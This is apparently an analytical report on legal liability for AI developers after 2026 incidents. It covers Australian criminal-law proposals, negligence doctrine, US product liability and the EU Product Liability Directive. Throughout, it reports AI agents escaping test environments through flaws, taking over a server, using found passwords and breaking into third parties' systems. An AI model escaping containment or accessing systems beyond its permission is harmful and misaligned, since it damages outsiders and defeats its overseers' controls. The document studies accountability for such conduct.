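The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), a transcript from 24 September, records Anthony Albanese describing "unauthorised access" to the Medicare portal. The main Australian hacking offence uses the same words, but it also requires intent and knowledge. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. According to Information Age, he said there would "obviously be legal consequences".

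By 10 November, the Guardian had reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny. Information Age reports that Albanese gave no direct answer when a journalist asked whether this was because the company hadn't technically broken the law. The official announcement that Bot Mutiny quotes calls the incident "unacceptable" and the disclosure "inadequate", but neither word is a finding that anyone committed a crime. The government hasn't published the review's findings, and no prosecutor appears to have announced a decision. The Guardian's report is good evidence that ministers don't expect a prosecution, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI did nothing criminal. An independent Director of Public Prosecutions, not the prime minister, decides whether to prosecute a federal offence.

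Recommendation 8 of the review is that the Attorney-General's Department consult the federal police, the Department of Home Affairs and others, and consider changing the criminal law. The recommendation has two options, and the government could adopt either or both.

One proposal is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The planned AI standards would require developers to maintain security controls, manage serious risks and allow independent evaluation of their models, among other duties. A company that flagrantly ignored these duties could be guilty even if no model had yet hurt anyone.

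The other is a separate failure-to-prevent offence. According to Information Age, a company would commit it if a model it had developed "engages in harmful conduct" and the company hadn't done what it reasonably could to stop that. The important change from the British offences is that the conduct only has to be harmful, not criminal, so nobody would need to decide what the agent intended or find a human accomplice.

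That solves the main problem, but it leaves unclear what counts as "harmful". The Medicare agent did so little damage that Albanese called the direct implications minor. A court might count the cost of investigating and repairing the portal as harm, or it might require something more serious. Parliament could avoid this question by listing unauthorised access to a computer as one kind of harmful conduct.

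The offence as worded also covers only developers. If the UK's AI Security Institute had run its tests in Australia, Anthropic could have been the defendant because it developed Mythos 5, while the institute would have fallen outside the offence even though it turned off the safeguards. A university group whose agent logs in to a drug company's server would also fall outside it. A developer can take fewer steps to prevent harm once somebody else is running its model, and a sensible test of what is reasonable would take this into account.

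### What counts as reasonable steps

Recommendation 8 doesn't specify who would have to prove what. Under the British offences, the company must prove that its procedures were good enough. The Australian wording seems to make the failure to take reasonable steps part of the offence, which would normally leave the prosecution to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. The burden of proof could decide many cases, because the developer usually has nearly all the evidence.

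Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, thinks the steps were obvious. He told Information Age that preventing such hacks can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. That is a good answer for most hacking tests, but not for the Medicare agent, which could hardly research medical spending offline.

OpenAI could have taken other precautions with that agent. It ran without the usual safeguards, which are normally removed to measure how well a model can hack, but this agent was researching medical spending. OpenAI also had a system in which a second model reviews risky commands before they run. In preliminary experiments on records from the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The company already recommended the system to customers, so a prosecutor would ask why its own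 research agents didn't use it. The experiments don't show that the system would have stopped the Medicare agent, whose break-in may have looked more like ordinary web research.

What counts as reasonable also changes as incidents accumulate. OpenAI has notified "dozens of third parties" about its models' activity, according to Information Age. A developer that runs a similar agent with the same gaps in 2027 will find it very hard to claim it had no reason to expect trouble.

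### Knowing whether the computer is loaded

Tony Burke's remark about people who didn't know that the computer was loaded compares AI to a gun.

The Court of Appeal considered almost the same excuse in *R v Lamb* (1967). A young man pointed a revolver at his best friend as a joke. It had two bullets in it, but neither was opposite the barrel, and he didn't know that pulling the trigger would turn the cylinder. When he fired, he killed his friend. Expert witnesses agreed that this was an understandable mistake for somebody who didn't know about revolvers. The court quashed his manslaughter conviction because he had not meant to hurt or frighten anyone, and because the trial judge hadn't properly asked the jury to consider whether he was criminally negligent.

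Burke's comparison therefore supports a crime of serious carelessness, not a rule that treats the company as if it had meant to break in. The comparison is more persuasive against some defendants than others. OpenAI builds these systems and had watched them get round its controls, so it is much closer to a gunsmith than to Lamb. An ordinary deployer may know as little about how an agent behaves as Lamb did about revolvers.

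In Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, Michael Duffy of Monash University welcomes the government's interest but expects problems in court with proof, foreseeability and fault. The new offence would reduce the problem of proving fault, since prosecutors would no longer need to find a guilty manager, but it wouldn't remove the other two. A court can't easily judge what steps were reasonable without asking what the developer could have foreseen.

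Criminal liability is also in some tension with the government's other plans. Australia learned about the Medicare intrusion because OpenAI reported it. If each report can become evidence in a criminal case, the next developer will consult its lawyers before it notifies the victim. The review seems to have anticipated this. Bot Mutiny reports that recommendation 4 asks the government to explore protections for developers that disclose incidents. Those protections would need to stop short of immunity, because otherwise a developer could escape liability for any amount of carelessness by reporting the incident promptly.

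Ed Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, expects civil penalties to be "much more useful". These are fines that a regulator seeks in a civil court, where the standard of proof is lower. He told Dynamic Business that workplace safety law works similarly, with civil penalties for unreasonable conduct and criminal charges for reckless disregard of safety.

His preference makes sense for an incident like the Medicare one, where the harm was small and most of the evidence of fault concerns missing precautions. But his comparison supports it less than it seems to. Australia's model workplace safety law makes even a simple failure to meet a safety duty a criminal offence, without proof of recklessness or injury, and reserves prison for the worst cases. That is closer to the review's first option than to a purely civil scheme.

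Walsh doubts that fines of either kind would have much effect on companies this rich, and wants the people who run them to be criminally liable. Recommendation 8 as published refers only to companies. If Parliament wanted to include executives, it could follow the workplace safety law, which requires officers to exercise due diligence over safety. An executive would then be guilty of failing to make sure that someone was watching the agents and that warnings reached people who could stop them, whether or not he knew about a particular break-in.

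## Negligence and what developers should have foreseen

A company that intended no harm and committed no crime may still have to pay for what its agent did. In a negligence claim, the victim must prove that the company's carelessness caused a kind of loss that courts compensate.

Two civil suits over OpenAI's agents are under way, though no victim of the attacks on private companies brought either. On 29 September 2026 the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that OpenAI calls the suit meritless. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a second suit. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of lacking proper safeguards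 and obstructing state investigations.

LASST relies on California's computer crime law. As Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains, this law covers someone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes access to it. OpenAI can respond that nobody there acted knowingly. A negligence claim avoids that defense, and Independent Tribune expects most civil suits over such intrusions to depend on negligence.

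### From duty to damages

If Hugging Face reversed its decision not to sue and brought a negligence claim in California, it would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty is the easiest element of negligence to establish if the attack damaged property. California law makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person. The duty is much less certain if the victim lost only money.

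To prove breach, Hugging Face would have to show what a reasonable developer would have done differently. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points to OpenAI's decision to run models with hacking abilities, and without their safety filters, in an environment that didn't contain them. Removing the filters was arguably necessary to measure what the models could do. It is harder to defend resuming the tests on 7 July, two days after staff found that agents had taken over an internal server. But the law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), notes that norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging, so there is no settled standard for judging that decision.

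Causation depends on which precaution Hugging Face says was missing. Before it resumed the tests, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, but agents soon got out through a different flaw. A claim that OpenAI should have repaired the first flaw sooner would probably fail, because the agents might well have escaped anyway. A claim that it should have kept the tests stopped, or cut the connection altogether, would be stronger.

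The damage would be what Hugging Face spent on recovering from the attack.

### The kind of harm, not the route

Foreseeability matters to duty, breach and causation. The central difficulty, according to *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), is that each side will describe the same accident differently. OpenAI's lawyers might ask who could have predicted that hundreds of agents would build a message board, escape through an unknown flaw and attack a website to learn about an automatic scorer. Hugging Face's lawyers would say that a hacking agent escaped and hacked somebody.

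Courts usually prefer the broader description of the harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that the defendant was liable even though the explosion was unforeseeable, because it was foreseeable that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might get burned.

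Judges still have some freedom in choosing the description. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner*, a worker was burned when a cover slipped into a vat of very hot liquid, reacted with it and caused an eruption. The Court of Appeal treated an eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, and the worker lost. Abungu reports a similar worry that two judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same AI accident.

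Abungu would reduce this uncertainty by having courts recognise broad categories of foreseeable harm when they decide whether a developer owes a duty. He argues that developers choose performance over predictability and shouldn't benefit when the result is unpredictable. This argument is strongest when a more predictable design was available. If nobody knows how to build an equally capable agent that behaves predictably, the developer's only real choice was whether to build the agent at all, and the proposal starts to resemble strict liability. It also covers only personal injury, which none of the 2026 intrusions caused.

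Courts hardly need a new doctrine to find the harm from a hacking test foreseeable if they describe that harm broadly. Anthropic told its models to break into a machine and set no limits on where they could look. Anyone who knew the models were online could have foreseen an attack on an outsider. The useful question for a court is whether Anthropic should have checked for internet access. OpenAI had more warning, since its staff had seen agents using the internet without permission in May. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control.

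The disclosures in July 2026 made the same risk public. A developer that runs a similar test now can't credibly claim that nobody had heard of agents leaving a test and attacking third parties. Alston & Bird warned clients on 30 July that the legal risk was becoming foreseeable, and a plaintiff could use such warnings to show what the industry knew. Monroy adds in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

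The July cases are less useful against an ordinary deployer because they mostly involved agents that somebody had told to hack, with the usual safeguards missing. The Medicare intrusion, which became public in September, is a better warning for the university group whose agent was only summarising drug trials. If in 2027 the group lets an agent use any password it finds, a court may well ask why. Even then, the group only has to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable risk, not eliminate it, and what counts as reasonable depends partly on what the precautions cost.

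### Weighing a precaution

American judges sometimes compare that cost with the risk by using a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The man who should have been looking after it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand held that the barge's owner was partly at fault, because having someone aboard during working hours would have been a reasonable precaution. On his formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent when

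B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P should be the amount of the reduction.

Anthropic found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. Suppose, for illustration, that each intrusive run caused $500,000 of losses. The expected loss was then about $21 per run but $3 million for the whole programme, which in reality produced three incidents. A manager who compared a $50,000 check of the internet settings with the $21 risk of the next run would make a bad mistake, because one check could protect every run.

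The costs and success rates in the next table are also invented. Each precaution is considered alone.

| Precaution | Burden for all runs | Share of intrusions prevented | Expected loss avoided | Does the formula require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the internet settings before starting | $50,000 | 90% | $2.7 million | Yes |
| Monitor every run automatically, at $5 each | About $0.7 million | 50% | $1.5 million | Yes |
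| Have a person watch every run, at $100 each | About $14.1 million | 90% | $2.7 million | No |

Whether the formula requires a precaution can depend on which others the developer has already taken. If the check has already removed 90% of the risk, $300,000 of expected loss remains. Automatic monitoring would prevent half of that loss, $150,000, but cost about $700,000, so the formula no longer requires it.

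That conclusion depends a lot on the assumed loss. Suppose one intrusion in a hundred hit a target such as a hospital network and cost $500 million, while the rest still cost $500,000. The average loss would rise to about $5.5 million. Monitoring would then save more than $1.6 million even with the check in place, so the developer would need both under the formula. None of the 2026 incidents shows how likely such a disaster is.

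The probability is uncertain too. Four of the six intrusive runs hit the same company, so the figure rests on three separate incidents, and chance could easily have produced one or seven. Anthropic also calculated the figure afterwards, so a court should judge Anthropic on what it could reasonably have estimated in April. The next developer, though, can start from Anthropic's figure.

The burden of a precaution includes what it takes away from the test, as well as money. The UK's AI Security Institute put its agents online on purpose, and disconnecting them would have made its test less informative. Anthropic had designed its test to run offline, so disconnecting its machines would have lost no realism and been a much smaller burden.

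Hand's formula counts a dollar of harm to an uninvolved company the same as a dollar the developer saves, even though that company gained nothing from the test. Some philosophers of tort law think this is the wrong way to decide what people owe each other. Juries are usually asked to judge what care a reasonable person would have taken, without using the formula.

### Whether the agent's choice breaks the chain

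A defendant can admit it was careless and still argue that someone else's later choice caused the harm. An AI developer might say that its agent, not the company, decided to attack the victim.

English courts considered a similar argument about young offenders. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), a group was working on an island under three officers, who allegedly went to bed and left them unattended. Seven escaped, took a yacht and damaged another moored nearby. The House of Lords held that the government could owe the second yacht's owner a duty of care, even though the offenders had chosen to do the damage. The risk that they would do something like this was the reason to supervise them. The argument is even weaker for an AI agent, which has no legal responsibility to share.

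California has now ruled out one version of this argument by statute. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which AB 316 added with effect from 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The wording covers the university group as well as OpenAI.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which that defence had succeeded, but described an attempt by Air Canada. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt about $812.

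AB 316 doesn't change what the plaintiff has to prove, and the defendant can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In a Californian civil case, OpenAI couldn't argue that it isn't liable because its agents acted by themselves. It could still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected them to attack Hugging Face, and a clever lawyer can often turn the first argument into the second.

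TechNet, an industry group, told legislators that AB 316 risked creating strict liability, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, said it wouldn't make a plaintiff's case easier to prove. The text fits the supporter's reading better. It stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, but LASST must still prove the knowledge that the computer crime law requires.

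### Weak passwords and a testing partner

The victim's own carelessness is a better defence, though usually a partial one. Anthropic's models got in by basic means such as weak passwords and pages that required no login. Since *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), California courts have reduced a careless victim's damages in proportion to its share of the fault. If a jury found that a company with weak passwords was 20% responsible for a $1 million loss, the company would recover $800,000. In Alabama and a few other states, the victim's carelessness can still defeat the claim entirely.

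Hugging Face might lose less on this ground. The exposed logins the agents used belonged to the site's users, and the agents also used more sophisticated methods. Weak passwords are so common that a developer should expect an escaped hacking agent to find some.

Anthropic could also blame Irregular, the testing partner with which it had the misunderstanding about internet access. But both companies had chances to prevent the incidents. Anthropic has acknowledged that checking every internet route beforehand, monitoring the runs live or reviewing the logs more thoroughly could have prevented them or made them less likely. It also thinks clearer instructions about what was off limits would probably have helped.

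If both companies were negligent, a Californian victim could generally collect all its economic losses from either one. Anthropic and Irregular would then divide the cost, perhaps under their contract. Irregular's fault would reduce what Anthropic ultimately paid but not the victim's compensation, unless Irregular alone was at fault.

### When the only loss is money

OpenAI's best defence against Hugging Face may be the economic loss rule, which isn't specific to AI. Under this rule, courts don't usually award damages for negligence when the victim has lost only money, without injury or damage to its property.

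In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller. A company that had hired the ship, but didn't own it, lost the use of it during the repairs. The Supreme Court held that the company couldn't recover this loss from the dry dock. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on accounts that an accounting firm had checked carelessly. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because the lender's relationship with the accountants wasn't close enough. Judges worry that liability for such losses would have no clear limit, since one careless act can cost thousands of people money.

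In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with a stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts talking plausibly about the markets. If a listener buys shares on the parrot's advice and loses money, the trader owes her nothing. Under the usual rule, the developer of an AI agent that negligently defrauds someone is in much the same position as the parrot's owner.

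He also considers a case much like the 2026 intrusions, in which an agent repeatedly enters a company's database without destroying anything, and the company has to spend a lot of money to understand the threat and protect itself. Ordinary tort law offers no compensation. Hugging Face could argue that it suffered property damage because the agents altered its machines so badly that it had to rebuild them. Courts disagree about whether corrupted software or data qualifies. The owner of the database that Claude Opus 4.7 read would have a harder time making that argument, because reading rows doesn't damage them.

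Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to create agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. For a computer intrusion, a court could borrow the definition of the wrong from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act but require only carelessness by the developer. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a claim proceed that an investment bank had negligently supervised an employee who defrauded an outsider. The bank allegedly should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud.

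Extending the duty to companies whose systems an agent enters seems sensible, because there are usually few of them and their losses are limited. Letting every Hugging Face customer sue over a lost afternoon's work would be much riskier. But no court is known to have adopted the duty for AI, so a victim would have to pay for a lawsuit to test it.

### Trespass to chattels

A victim could instead sue for an intentional tort such as trespass to chattels, which protects movable property, including computers, from interference. The defendant must have intended the contact but needn't have intended any harm. An honest mistake is no defense. In *Ranson v. Kitner* (1889), hunters who shot a dog they had mistaken for a wolf had to pay its owner.

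The hunters meant to shoot that animal, whereas nobody at OpenAI meant to access Hugging Face's computers and nobody at Anthropic meant to access a real company's. Claude Opus 4.7 is more like the hunters, because it targeted a particular machine that it took for part of an exercise, but its developer can't be assumed to share that intention.

Proving harm can also be difficult. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff after the company told him to stop. The Supreme Court of California rejected Intel's claim because the emails hadn't damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. An agent that copies a database might not damage or impair the computers it accesses either.

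### Proving which precaution was missing

The great advantage of negligence is that it can cover almost any careless decision. Ramakrishnan argues that it applies to tests inside a company as naturally as to products on sale. Product defect claims may not cover an agent the developer never sold. Negligence also takes account of an activity's benefits, so it needn't discourage testing that makes models safer.

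The main objection to negligence liability is that the victim has to identify what the developer did wrong. An agent's tendency to cheat may come from thousands of training tasks that the victim can't inspect. Even a victim who had the developer's records would need an expert to explain them. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent experts used to work for the leading AI companies and may still own shares in them, and that testing organisations depend on those companies for access to models.

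The victims in 2026 have unusually good access to evidence, because OpenAI published a detailed timeline and Anthropic listed precautions that might have worked. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a defendant's repairs after an accident to prove negligence, but many admit the defendant's own analysis of what went wrong. That may lead the next developer to publish a much shorter report.

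Ramakrishnan would help victims by adapting an old rule about circumstantial evidence. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He couldn't say what the warehouse staff had done wrong, but the court held that barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. Ramakrishnan would treat an AI agent's conduct as a malfunction if it would be a serious crime or intentional tort when done by a person. The victim could then take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Anat Lior, a law professor whom Axios quotes, gives the simpler example of a driverless car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault without seeing the car's data.

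The comparison with a falling barrel is less convincing for a new technology. People knew how warehouses worked, but nobody yet has enough experience with agents to say that they break into strangers' computers only when somebody has been careless. Anthropic could point out that 141,000 runs ended without a known intrusion. Still, inferring carelessness seems fair where an agent was supposed to be confined, because the developer, unlike the victim, knows what safeguards were in place.

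Better evidence wouldn't help the victim if the developer took reasonable care, because it would only confirm that nobody owes the victim anything. A developer can check the connections, watch the runs, stop at the first warning and still be defeated by a flaw that nobody could have found. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders. It plainly isn't for this victim, which has to rebuild its machines without compensation.

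## Product liability for AI agents

Product liability would let someone harmed by an AI agent sue without showing that anyone had been careless. Under this branch of tort law, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries the defect causes. A court examines the product's condition, so the maker's state of mind doesn't matter.

California adopted the rule in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). A man was using a power tool his wife had given him when a piece of wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. The state's supreme court held the manufacturer liable without proof of negligence. It wanted the companies that put defective products on the market to bear the cost of the injuries, because the people injured can do little to protect themselves.

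Product liability is attractive for AI agents because nobody has to decide what the agent intended or what its developer knew. However, it mainly protects people who are injured or whose belongings are damaged, and the victims of the 2026 intrusions were mostly companies and public bodies that lost time and money.

### American tests for a defective design

A cracked bottle has a manufacturing defect because it differs from the bottles its maker meant to produce. If every bottle is too thin, the design is defective. All copies of an AI model have the same learned parameters, so an agent that breaks into a server once in 20,000 runs most likely has a design defect that rarely shows.

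In California, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. This is one of two tests the state's supreme court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over dangerous conversations with ChatGPT, make this argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

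In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited the test to cases where ordinary users can judge a product's minimum safety from everyday experience. Someone who asks an agent to summarise drug trials doesn't expect it to log in to a stranger's server, which seems to meet the test, but jurors may have no everyday experience of how an agent should treat a password it finds online. Expectations can also fall, because each publicised break-in gives a developer's lawyer another reason to argue that ordinary users know agents break into servers.

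The owner of the server may have a product liability claim despite never having bought the agent. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a new car's drive shaft came loose and the car veered into another. California's supreme court let the people in the other car sue the manufacturer, reasoning that bystanders need more protection than buyers because they can't inspect the product.

The other way to prove a design defect is to compare risk with utility. A jury considers how likely and serious the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, how much that design would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states make the plaintiff prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

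For an agent that exceeds its task, the alternative design might be the same agent with a second model that reviews risky commands before they run. OpenAI already recommends such a system to customers, so a developer would struggle to argue that it is infeasible. As an invented example, suppose an agent carries out 10 million tasks a year and breaks into someone else's system in ten of them, causing an average loss of $500,000 each time. A reviewer that costs two cents a task, or $200,000 a year, and stops eight of the ten break-ins would avoid $4 million in losses.

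The reviewer would also block some harmless commands. If it wrongly interrupted one task in 50, and each interruption cost the user $10 of time, the total cost would be $2.2 million, and the reviewer would still be worth having. At one task in 20, the total would be $5.2 million, and the plaintiff would probably lose. The outcome could therefore depend on how often the reviewer raises false alarms, and the developer, not the plaintiff, has that data.

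Weighing costs against risks looks a lot like a negligence test, and critics say it brings fault back into a supposedly strict rule. One difference is that the jury judges the design, so a developer can't defend a bad design by showing that its staff worked hard on it.

A well-designed product can still be defective if its maker fails to warn about a risk. In California, the risk must have been known or knowable at the time, which is easy to show for agents released since July 2026. The owner of the server never sees the warning, so she would have to show that the user, if warned, would have restricted the agent or not run it.

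### Whether AI software is a product

All these tests assume a product. American courts have often treated software as a service or information. Character Technologies relied on that view when Megan Garcia sued it over the death of her son, who had used its chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let her design-defect claim proceed. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain that the court treated the chatbot as a product because the alleged harms came from defects in its design. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), the court explicitly rejected the argument that software can never be a product.

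*Garcia* is one trial court's ruling, made before either side had proved anything, and it doesn't bind other courts. The National Law Review notes that the court refused in July 2025 to certify the question for an early appeal.

Courts made little progress on the question in 2026. In March, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features that harmed young users, but SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* calls it a negligence verdict. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit that blames ChatGPT for a man killing his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the judge was deciding only whether the case could run alongside similar ones in state court.

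OpenAI still disputes that ChatGPT is a product. It made that argument to a Florida federal court in October, in three suits over a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Plaintiffs' lawyers prepare for courts to rule either way on the question. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges defective design and failure to warn under both strict product liability and negligence.

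An agent that breaks into a server is probably easier to classify as a product than a chatbot is. Most of the chatbot cases concern words, so developers can argue that the plaintiff is really complaining about ideas. That argument doesn't fit an agent that logs in with somebody else's password, because the login doesn't express an idea.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product. It covers AI systems that people use over the internet as well as programs they install, and it treats the developer as the manufacturer.

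A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider all the circumstances, including:

- the product's design and instructions, and how people will foreseeably use it
- any ability to go on learning after its release
- the foreseeable effect of other products that people connect to it
- safety rules, including those on cybersecurity
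- when it left the manufacturer's control, which for software includes the power to supply updates

The European Union states in the recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm it causes. A long list of warnings doesn't make a defective product safe.

A developer has a narrower defence if it can prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. This might protect the first developer whose agent fails in an entirely new way. The defence would be hard to use if an agent broke into a system with a stray password, since several developers have already published examples of this.

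The Directive also deals with the shortage of evidence that troubles victims in negligence cases. If a claimant makes a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form, with protection for trade secrets. Several presumptions then help the claimant:

| What the claimant or court establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
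| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

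The developer can rebut any of them. Wiping a stranger's disk when asked for a literature summary seems an obvious malfunction. It is less obvious when an agent told to test a network's security strays onto the wrong machine.

Only human beings can claim. They can recover for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and for the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. Purely economic loss or a breach of privacy doesn't give them a claim by itself.

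### Which countries are ready

The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (a correction in May changed the date from 9 December). It therefore doesn't cover the models behind the 2026 intrusions, which were already in use by then.

Member states have until 9 December to write the EU Product Liability Directive into national law, and many are late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve others had drafts. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest along of these and aimed to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven were at an early stage, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria had finished consulting on a draft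 by 12 November, but that the government had still not sent parliament a bill by 4 December.

These delays could affect victims, because individuals generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until a country passes its law, its courts must apply existing national rules and interpret them in line with the Directive as far as they can.

The rules will also differ a little between countries. Finland, for example, won't allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

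### A research model that nobody sold

Suppose that in 2027 a developer tests a research prototype it never intends to release, and the prototype's agents attack another company, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

A strict product liability claim in the United States would probably fail because the rule covers companies that sell or otherwise distribute products commercially. The claim might fail even if the model is also on public sale. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale when it attacked Hugging Face, but the copies in the test lacked the filters and standing instructions that customers get, so OpenAI could argue that it had never sold the product that did the damage.

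The Directive goes further and covers a product that a company "puts into service", which means using it for the first time in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity, without having placed it on the market. Someone who develops a product for their own use also counts as a manufacturer. The recitals give lifts, machinery and medical devices as examples of products that may be put into service, and a court might or might not extend the idea to a prototype in a test. If the test ran on machines in Texas, the developer would have a good argument that it had never put the prototype into service in the EU, even if the agents reached a server in Paris.

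The company they attacked would get nothing in either event, because it isn't a human being.

### A released agent working for a customer

Suppose the agent that copied the drug company's trial data was on public sale and the university group had bought it.

This time the developer has clearly sold something. In the United States, the drug company could sue as a bystander, but it would have to persuade the court that the agent is a product with a defective design. It would then face the economic loss rule, which applies to product claims as well as negligence.

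The drug company can't claim under the Directive. The patients whose details were in the database are individuals, but the Directive distinguishes a leak from the destruction of data, so they would need to rely on data protection law. The university group can't claim under the Directive either if the agent wastes its money. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a business that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money that the agent loses.

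The answer changes if the server belongs to a retired teacher and the agent deletes her family photographs. She could claim the cost of recovering them, unless she could restore them for free from a backup. If she also gave private lessons, she couldn't claim for her worksheets, because the Directive excludes data used even partly for work. She could, however, claim for a computer the agent ruined, even if she used it for both lessons and personal purposes.

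| What happens | Strict product liability in the US | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased prototype attacks a company | Probably none, because nobody sold it | None, because the victim is a company |
| A released agent copies a company's database | Probably none, because the loss is purely economic | None |
| A released agent destroys a company's data | Arguable, because courts disagree about whether data are property | None |
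| A released agent deletes someone's family photographs | Arguable, for the same reason | Yes, if the agent is defective and recovery costs money |
| A released agent crashes a hospital's systems and a patient is injured | Yes, if the agent is a defective product | Yes, if the agent is defective |

A victim who qualifies under the Directive can choose whom to sue. If a start-up built the agent on another company's model, the start-up is the agent's manufacturer, and the model's developer can also be liable if the model was defective. The university group's carelessness wouldn't reduce the teacher's compensation, but her use of a weak password might.

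### The withdrawn directive

Businesses could have gained more from a second European law, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. It would have helped people and companies with fault-based claims by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. A business would still have needed a national rule that compensated its kind of loss.

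The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The intrusions revived the argument. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate about who should answer for harm during testing, before a model is on sale. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the rules to cover testing and development, which would close the gap for unreleased models. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. The Act regulates developers and lets authorities fine them, but it doesn't create a claim for damages.

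### Bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The act would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. That classification would end the argument over *Garcia*.

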